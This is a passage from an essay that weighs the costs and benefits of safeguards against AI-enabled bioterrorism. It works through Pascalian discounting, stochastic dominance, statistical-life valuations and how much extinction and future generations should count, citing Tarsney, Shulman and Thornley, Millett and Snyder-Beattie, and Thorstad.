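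Other estimates of what money can achieve are mostly higher. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* very roughly estimates that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.01% would cost between $1.1 billion and $3.5 trillion a year. If that is an absolute reduction, each dollar of a year's spending lowers the probability by between 3 in 10<sup>17</sup> and 9 in 10<sup>14</sup>. Tarsney also cites a 2017 estimate by Todd that $100 billion could lower extinction risk by one percentage point, or 1 in 10<sup>13</sup> per dollar. Both estimates cover extinction from any cause, so a donor who can choose among causes may do better than one who funds only biosecurity. Tarsney acknowledges that such figures arguably involve even more guesswork than estimates of the risk itself.

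| Who acts | What they help to prevent | Reduction in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and the whole industry | An epidemic with over 100,000 deaths, if AI has enabled half of non-experts | 1 in 120 per year |
| One developer, with an assumed 1% of that effect | The same | 1 in 12,000 per year |
| All donors together, giving $250 billion | Extinction through biotechnology | 1 in 100,000 by 2100 |
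| One donor, giving $3,500 | The same | 1 in 7 trillion by 2100 |
| One donor, giving $1 | The same | 1 in 25 quadrillion by 2100 |

### One dollar and one vote

The effect of a single dollar is below even Monton's discounting threshold of about 5 in 10<sup>16</sup>. If donors ignored every effect below that threshold, they would ignore a gift of $10 but count a gift of $100, so paying the $100 in ten instalments would change the answer. Dividing the probability of an attack by city and week until every part is negligible has the same fault. The small effect of one dollar therefore can't show that the gift is Pascalian, and a donor has to consider the whole effort that the dollar supports.

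People accept this reasoning about elections. In Lewis's case, one voter among 10 million has at best a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result, and perhaps only 1 in 10 million. A $3,500 gift is at least 700,000 times less likely to make the difference. The biggest weakness in the comparison, though, is that even all the donors together would almost certainly not change the outcome. If every donor kept their part of the $250 billion, humanity would meet the same fate in 99,999 cases out of 100,000. The winner's voters, by contrast, would certainly have changed the result if they had all stayed at home, so each of them has a share in something that makes a difference for sure.

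Being part of a joint effort therefore justifies a gift only as far as the effort is justified. On Tarsney's figures, the effort to prevent extinction lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000 over the rest of the century, which is ten times Lewis's threshold but a tenth of Buffon's. With the superforecasters' estimate for engineered pathogens, the reduction is one in a million, which equals Lewis's threshold. A critic can reasonably call that a borderline case, particularly since the effect of the money is a guess.

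The comparison with voting works much better for limited-casualty attacks. If AI gave half of non-experts the necessary skill, the experts' package would prevent a large epidemic about once every 120 years. Someone who contributed a millionth of the package for ten years would have about a 1 in 12 million chance of preventing one, close to the lower figure for a vote. Anyone who thinks voting for the public benefit is sensible has no reason to dismiss this person's work as a Pascalian bet.

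### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

A donor may still doubt that expected value is the right standard for such long shots. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) argues from a much weaker principle, that nobody should choose a stochastically dominated option. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second ticket can lose when the first wins, but it still dominates because it gives the same chance of winning at least $1 and a better chance of winning $2. Tarsney knows of no widely discussed theory of rational choice that allows someone to prefer the first ticket.

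The principle seems too weak to settle any question about safeguards, because a sure benefit always gives a better chance of doing at least some good than a safeguard does. Tarsney's main example is an option with equal chances of saving two lives and causing one death. It saves half a life on average, but it doesn't dominate doing nothing, because doing nothing guarantees that no one is harmed.

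The comparison changes if what matters is the total amount of good in the world and nobody knows what the total is. Count that good in lives, and suppose that each whole number in the relevant range has a one-in-a-million chance of being the total before anyone acts. Now pick any target:

- If the option saves two lives, it reaches the target in worlds that would have fallen short by one or two.
- If the option causes a death, it misses the target only in the world that would have met it exactly.

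The gamble can help in two ways and hurt in one, each with a probability of one in 2 million. It therefore raises the chance of reaching each target in the range by one in 2 million compared with doing nothing.

For full dominance, this has to hold for extremely good and extremely bad totals too. Probabilities must therefore fall off no faster than an exponential curve towards both extremes, which rules out a bell curve. If they do, a fairly modest spread can be enough. Tarsney considers someone who is 95% sure that the total lies within a range of 1,000 lives, and an option that has a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving two lives. Expected value favours the option if the smaller chance is above 25%, and the option dominates doing nothing if that chance is above about 25.2%.

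In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney argues that our real uncertainty is far wider. Nobody knows to within billions how many humans have ever lived, or whether the lives of past animals were good or bad overall. The toll of a limited-casualty attack is small compared with billions of lives. Suppose the experts' package would certainly cause 500 deaths, perhaps by delaying medical research, but would have a 0.85% chance of saving 100,000 lives. It would save 850 lives in expectation, more than the 500 lost. If our uncertainty is this wide and the probabilities of extreme values fall off slowly enough, the package stochastically dominates doing nothing. Even someone who dislikes long shots would then have to support it if they want the world to contain as much good as possible.

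### Where dominance gives out

A long shot that succeeds with probability p can't raise the chance of reaching any level of value by more than p, however large the gain. A sure gain of s lives raises the chance of reaching a middling level by roughly s divided by the spread of the background uncertainty, which Tarsney measures as the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The long shot therefore dominates the sure gain only if p is greater than about s divided by the spread. If the spread is a trillion lives, a long shot dominates saving one life for certain only if its probability is more than about one in a trillion.

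Unlike a discounting threshold, this cut-off depends on what the donor gives up. A $1 gift buys 1/3,500 of the probability that a $3,500 gift buys, but it would also have saved only 1/3,500 of a life elsewhere. Both gifts therefore fall on the same side of the cut-off, and splitting the larger one into instalments changes nothing.

Whether the donor's $3,500 gift dominates saving one life is a close call. Preventing extinction may not lead to the vast future that makes it so valuable, and Tarsney allows for this by dividing the probability by as much as 100. That lowers his cautious estimate for the gift to 1.4 in 10<sup>15</sup>, at which the gift dominates only if the spread exceeds about 700 trillion lives. On Todd's estimate, a spread of about 300 billion would be enough. Tarsney's minimum for the spread lies between these two thresholds, and he thinks it very likely that the gift dominates.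 But he reaches that minimum by counting past animals. If only humans counted and the spread were, say, 10 billion lives, the gift would not dominate on either estimate.

It is strange for a biosecurity decision to depend on how well fish lived millions of years ago, much as Wilkinson thought it strange that a choice today might depend on ancient Egypt. The argument also applies only to people who care about the total good in the world. A health ministry that counts deaths among its own citizens is uncertain about far fewer lives, and a severe epidemic could be large compared with that uncertainty. The ministry can still defend its safeguards by their expected value, but dominance may not require them.

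Tarsney regards the cut-off as an advantage because it blocks the most extreme demands. At any moment, you might be carrying a new pathogen that causes no symptoms in you but could end humanity if you passed it on. Someone who maximised expected value, and accepted the largest estimates of humanity's future, might have to avoid restaurants and wear full protective equipment to work every day. Stochastic dominance doesn't require these precautions, because they reduce the risk by too little relative to the burden they impose, no matter how many future lives are at stake.

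## How much extinction adds to the calculation

Safeguards against AI-enabled bioterrorism may be worth having even if future lives don't count. One can check this by estimating the safeguards' value to people alive today, then adding extinction and future generations to see what changes.

### A case that leaves out future generations

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make the case for the living alone. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters together. They want the US government to fund measures such as prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety, at a cost of less than $400 billion over ten years. They judge this spending by cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies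 already apply to transport and environmental rules:

1. The measures lower the ten-year probability of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so the measures lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million per statistical life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth about $1.27 trillion.
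5. If the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, a discount rate of 7% a year reduces this to $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07<sup>10</sup> = $646 billion.

The benefit comfortably exceeds the cost, even with no value placed on foreigners or on the existence of future generations. Americans who are already alive would gain about 80% of the life-years saved, a share worth $517 billion.

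The values of a statistical life and the discount rates come from government agencies, but the 0.1 percentage points are Shulman and Thornley's judgement. They ask the reader to imagine a vast set of worlds that fit our evidence, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This illustrates the claim but isn't evidence for it. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate, which makes the benefits more than 20 times the cost at $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate. The cost is partly a judgement too, though the items they list come to only about $320 billion.

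On their cautious assumptions, the measures would need to lower the risk by only 0.062 percentage points, or 1 in 1,600, to break even. At $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, 1 in 4,000 would be enough. Both reductions are hundreds of times larger than Lewis's threshold of one in a million, though a critic may doubt that the measures would achieve even the smaller one.

The argument does not apply directly to biosecurity. The superforecasters' estimate implies about a 0.1% chance per decade that an engineered pathogen will kill at least 10% of humanity, so biosecurity measures alone would have to eliminate nearly all of that risk to reduce it by 0.1 percentage points. For pandemics, however, Shulman and Thornley have a second argument that does not depend on forecasting unprecedented events. They cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that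 bad have happened about once a century, so the annual risk is about 1%, and lowering it by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. This argument supports vaccines and early detection, which also protect against attacks, but not AI systems that refuse dangerous requests, since a refusal cannot stop a natural virus.

The economist Charles Jones reaches a similar conclusion about existential risk from AI in general. He reasons that a society that values a life at $10 million would pay $100,000 to spare one person a 1% chance of death, which exceeds annual US GDP per person of about $86,000 (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if future generations are given no value.

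### Should future generations count?

Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave out future generations. They argue that a government that treated the absence of future people as an overwhelming loss would have to demand extreme sacrifices from the living for tiny reductions in risk. It might, for example, cut pensions and medical care to pay for self-sufficient underground colonies. Voters would not accept this, so the argument from future generations "overshoots" and cannot guide a democracy.

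Toby Ord replied that future generations should count and that counting them need not lead to such extremes. People who think everyone matters equally wherever they were born can still limit the sacrifices a government may demand of its own citizens, and so can people who think everyone matters equally whenever they live. Ord added that many moral traditions have their own reasons to see extinction as especially bad, such as a duty not to break a chain of 10,000 generations. He suggested 1% of the world's annual output as a long-term target for spending on existential risks. He is right that concern for the future is compatible with moderation. But a finance ministry can't work out from his reply how much risk reduction a billion dollars has to buy, as it can from cost-benefit analysis.

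Shulman and Thornley would include future generations to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for them. If Americans would contribute an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* similarly suggests basing policy on the majority's view of future lives. That view may be unstable. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, the share of people who thought extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction rose from 23% to 50% when the researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences.

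### The price of an attack that humanity survives

In GovAI's model, AI systems that passed both capability tests without further safeguards would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, valued at about $100 billion. Cost-benefit analysis supports a safeguard if it costs less than the value of the deaths it prevents. The table shows the most safeguards could cost each year and still be worthwhile, using the Department of Transportation's low, main and high values for preventing a death.

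| Value of a statistical life | Safeguards remove all the added risk | Half | A tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 million | $84 billion | $42 billion | $8.4 billion |
| $11.8 million | $142 billion | $71 billion | $14 billion |
| $16.5 million | $198 billion | $99 billion | $20 billion |

These amounts are limits on the total cost to society, including any harm from delayed medical research. They also apply an American value to deaths worldwide. People in poorer countries can pay much less for safety, so a global average based on what people pay would be lower. If it were a fifth of $11.8 million, the three limits would be $28 billion, $14 billion and $2.8 billion. Using one value for everyone is easier to defend morally, but it doesn't measure what the people at risk would pay.

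A US government that counted only its own citizens would include about 500 of the 12,000 expected deaths a year, valued at $5.8 billion. It could justify spending $580 million a year on a safeguard that removed a tenth of the risk.

All these limits assume that AI has passed the tests. Someone who gives that a 10% chance should divide them by ten, and someone who prefers the estimate of GovAI's six expert reviewers (2,000 added deaths) should divide them by six. Together, these changes reduce $142 billion to about $2.4 billion, slightly less than the $3 billion that, according to Shulman and Thornley, the United States spent on biosecurity in 2019. So even on fairly sceptical assumptions there is a case for some safeguards, though perhaps not for expensive ones.

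### Adding extinction

Suppose AI also adds a one-in-a-million chance each year of an attack that kills everyone. This figure equals Lewis's threshold and is close to the superforecasters' estimate for engineered pathogens from all sources.

If only the 8 billion people now alive count, a one-in-a-million annual chance of extinction adds 0.000001 × 8 billion = 8,000 expected deaths a year. If future people also count, and humanity would otherwise have lasted another billion years with 10 billion people born each century, extinction would also prevent 10<sup>17</sup> future lives. The same chance then adds an expected loss of 10<sup>11</sup>, or 100 billion, future lives a year.

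| Lives that count | Limited-casualty attacks | Extinction | Extinction's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present lives, with extinction discounted to zero | 12,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Present lives | 12,000 | 8,000 | 40% |
| Present lives and 10<sup>17</sup> future lives | 12,000 | 100 billion | 99.99999% |

The first column of numbers stays the same throughout. Someone who ignores one-in-a-million risks still has 12,000 expected deaths to prevent, and every limit in the previous table still applies. At $11.8 million per life, counting the extinction of people now alive raises the value of removing the whole added risk from $142 billion to $236 billion a year. Counting future lives as well raises it to about $1.2 quintillion, roughly 40,000 times the annual output of the United States. At that value, almost no safeguard would be too expensive, even if it removed only a thousandth of the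 risk.

With 10<sup>17</sup> future lives at stake, extinction outweighs the 12,000 deaths if its annual probability is above about 1 in 8 trillion. If only present lives count, the probability must be above 1.5 in a million. The fanaticism objection is therefore a strong reply to someone who uses future lives to justify safeguards at any cost, but it barely affects the calculation based on present lives.

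Extinction's 40% share depends heavily on its assumed probability. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's lowest estimate, 1.6 in 100 million a year, gives about 130 expected deaths and a share of 1%. The biorisk experts' estimate, 0.013% a year, gives about a million expected deaths and a share of 99%. That estimate covers states and accidents as well as terrorism, but a reader who accepts it has reason to worry most about extinction even without counting future generations. The share also depends on the 12,000 figure. Using means instead of medians would roughly quadruple that figure and lower extinction's share from 40% to about 14%.

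*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about the fear that a particle collider could destroy the Earth, prices extinction in the same way. It multiplies $5 million per life by a population of about 6 billion to get $30 quadrillion, then adds future generations at $129,000 for each year of life. It also rejects Judge Richard Posner's use of a lower value of life for very small risks, arguing that people may accept disproportionately little money to run a tiny risk, but any resulting death is just as bad. If Posner was right, each of the 8,000 deaths from extinction should be valued at less than each of the 12,000 from limited-casualty attacks.

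### What preventing extinction costs

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost of saving a year of life by preventing extinction. They assumed that bringing the world's health systems up to international standards for a century would cost $250 billion. They also assumed that this would reduce deaths from ordinary biological attacks by 20% but the risk of extinction by only 1%, because anyone who tried to end humanity would probably design a pathogen to defeat medical defences. Extinction would eliminate about 10<sup>16</sup> future years of life. Dividing the cost by the expected years saved gives the second column of the table. The third column discounts future costs and benefits at 5% a year, which largely removes distant generations from the calculation.

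| Basis of the extinction estimate | Cost per life-year, all future lives counted | Cost per life-year, discounted at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | $0.13 to $5 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Research on dangerous viruses | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Power laws for terrorism and war | $18 to $50 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

For comparison, they calculated that the same spending would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million per life-year if it only prevented disasters with 10,000 to 100,000 deaths, which they expected once a century. They therefore concluded that preventing extinction is at least 100 times more cost-effective than standard biosecurity. Rich countries usually consider $100,000 per year of healthy life a reasonable price for medical care. With discounting, the spending meets that standard only under the survey's estimate of extinction risk, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie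 acknowledged that health care is the better purchase under their more conservative models.

The discounted figures imply that preventing extinction costs $100,000 per life-year when the annual risk is about 2.6 in a million. At the assumed risk of one in a million, it costs about $260,000 per life-year, which looks somewhat too expensive but not absurd.

GovAI's estimates also change the comparison with ordinary biosecurity. If AI passed both tests and expected deaths stayed at 14,000 a year for a century, preventing a fifth of them for $250 billion would cost about $18,000 per life-year before discounting. This assumes each person saved lives another 50 years. Risk is unlikely to stay constant for a century, but a government that discounts the distant future might then do better to concentrate on limited-casualty attacks, contrary to the 2017 advice.

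Extinction risk may itself be a reason to discount future benefits. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, find that it makes people more impatient, because they are less sure anyone will be around to benefit from their investments. A greater threat thus weakens the incentive to prevent it. Growiec and Prettner offer this to explain why humanity spends too little on preventing catastrophes, not to justify it.

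### How many future lives are at stake

Thorstad's main objection is that 10<sup>16</sup> or 10<sup>17</sup> future lives is far too high an estimate. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2024) argues that correcting it could threaten the whole case for prioritizing extinction prevention. As the earlier working paper details, preventing an extinction-level attack does not guarantee a billion more years, because something else may end humanity first. If the risk from all causes is 20% per century, humanity can expect to survive only about four more centuries, which amounts to 40 billion future lives at 10 billion per century.

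Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate from virus research puts the cost per life-year at between $31 and $1,600. A background risk of 20% per century raises that to between $12,500 and $625,000. Thorstad adds that measures taken today will probably not reduce the risk in distant centuries. If they reduce it only in this century, the cost rises to between $60,000 and $3.1 million. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

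Populations may also shrink. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if birth rates settle at the low levels many demographers expect. With 30 billion future lives at stake, a one-in-a-million annual risk of extinction means an expected loss of 38,000 lives a year, counting people already alive. With 40 billion, the expected loss is 48,000 a year, or 80% of the total when the 12,000 from limited-casualty attacks are included. Extinction would still be the larger problem, but it could be taken into account in an ordinary budget.

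A companion article, *High risk, low reward*, derives a more general result from the assumption that every century of human life is equally valuable and carries the same extinction risk. Halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% then gives a 10% chance of gaining five centuries (this one and four more), or half a century in expectation. Halving it from 2% to 1% gives a 1% chance of gaining 50 centuries, which is also half a century. Higher risk makes a measure more likely to matter but shortens the future it protects, and the two effects cancel out. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only one century of human life. People who think extinction is likely therefore can't also assume that preventing it has astronomical value.

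### The time of perils

The usual reply is that the risk will not stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilisation passes through a "time of perils" between learning to destroy itself and learning to control its technology. If humanity survives this period, it may be safe for a very long time.

*High risk, low reward* accepts that this could restore the astronomical values, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk very low. Suppose that the risk is 20% per century during the time of perils and 0.1% afterwards. Lowering this century's risk by a tenth then adds an expected 16 centuries of human life if the perils last two centuries, 2.8 if they last ten and only 0.1 if they last fifty. With two dangerous centuries, humanity can expect about 640 more centuries, or 6.4 trillion lives. The assumed one-in-a-million risk would then mean an expected loss of 6.4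 million lives a year, over 500 times the toll of limited-casualty attacks.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, but has not explained how this would reduce the risk a thousandfold. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that richer societies will spend more on safety, as they have on the environment. But in his model the danger comes from consumption, while the danger of bioterrorism comes from technology, and new safety technologies can also create risks. As more people become able to make a virus, there is little reason to expect bioterrorism to decline on its own.

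Nobody knows whether the time of perils will end, and this uncertainty favours the larger estimates. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes Nick Beckstead's view that giving humanity a very high or very low chance of surviving for a billion years would be overconfident. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, mentions a possible future of 10<sup>52</sup> people, more than 10<sup>41</sup> times Geruso and Spears's projection. Someone who gives a 1% chance to a future of 10<sup>17</sup> lives, and otherwise expects 40 billion, should expect about 10<sup>15</sup> lives. The expected loss from extinction is then a billion lives a year.

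But the astronomical part of that figure depends on an attack ending humanity this year and on humanity otherwise lasting a billion years. If the probabilities of these are one in a million and 1%, the combined probability is 1 in 100 million a year. If the long future has only a one-in-a-million chance, it still adds 100,000 lives a year to the calculation, but the combined probability is one in a trillion, well below the 10<sup>−10</sup> that Lewis thinks reasonably counts as Pascalian. Thorstad's corrections thus don't eliminate the huge values unless one is nearly certain of the corrections, but they make those values depend on much smaller probabilities, where the fanaticism objection has more force.

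### Long futures and smaller disasters

Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, points out that preventing extinction makes a long miserable future more likely as well as a long happy one. Multiplying by 10<sup>17</sup> lives therefore assumes that the good futures outweigh the bad ones. Counting the 12,000 deaths as a loss doesn't require that assumption, because the people who would die are already alive and generally want to stay alive.

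Attacks that don't cause extinction can also affect future generations. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden examine the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that killing everyone would be far worse than killing 99% because it would prevent all later generations. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective?*, they show that preventing some smaller population shocks can be as valuable as preventing extinction.

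Counting the future lives lost through limited-casualty attacks could reverse the result of the calculation with 10<sup>17</sup> future lives. The 12,000 added deaths are 1.5 millionths of the world's population. If the population never made up the loss, every later generation would be smaller by the same fraction, and the expected loss would be 1.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> future lives for each year of added risk. The expected loss from extinction is only 10<sup>11</sup>, so its share of the total would fall from almost 100% back to 40%. This is an extreme case, because populations often recover at least partly from epidemics. But even if they made up 99% of the loss, the world would still lose 1.5 billion future lives a year in expectation to limited-casualty attacks. A calculation that counts future generations only for extinction omits those lives.
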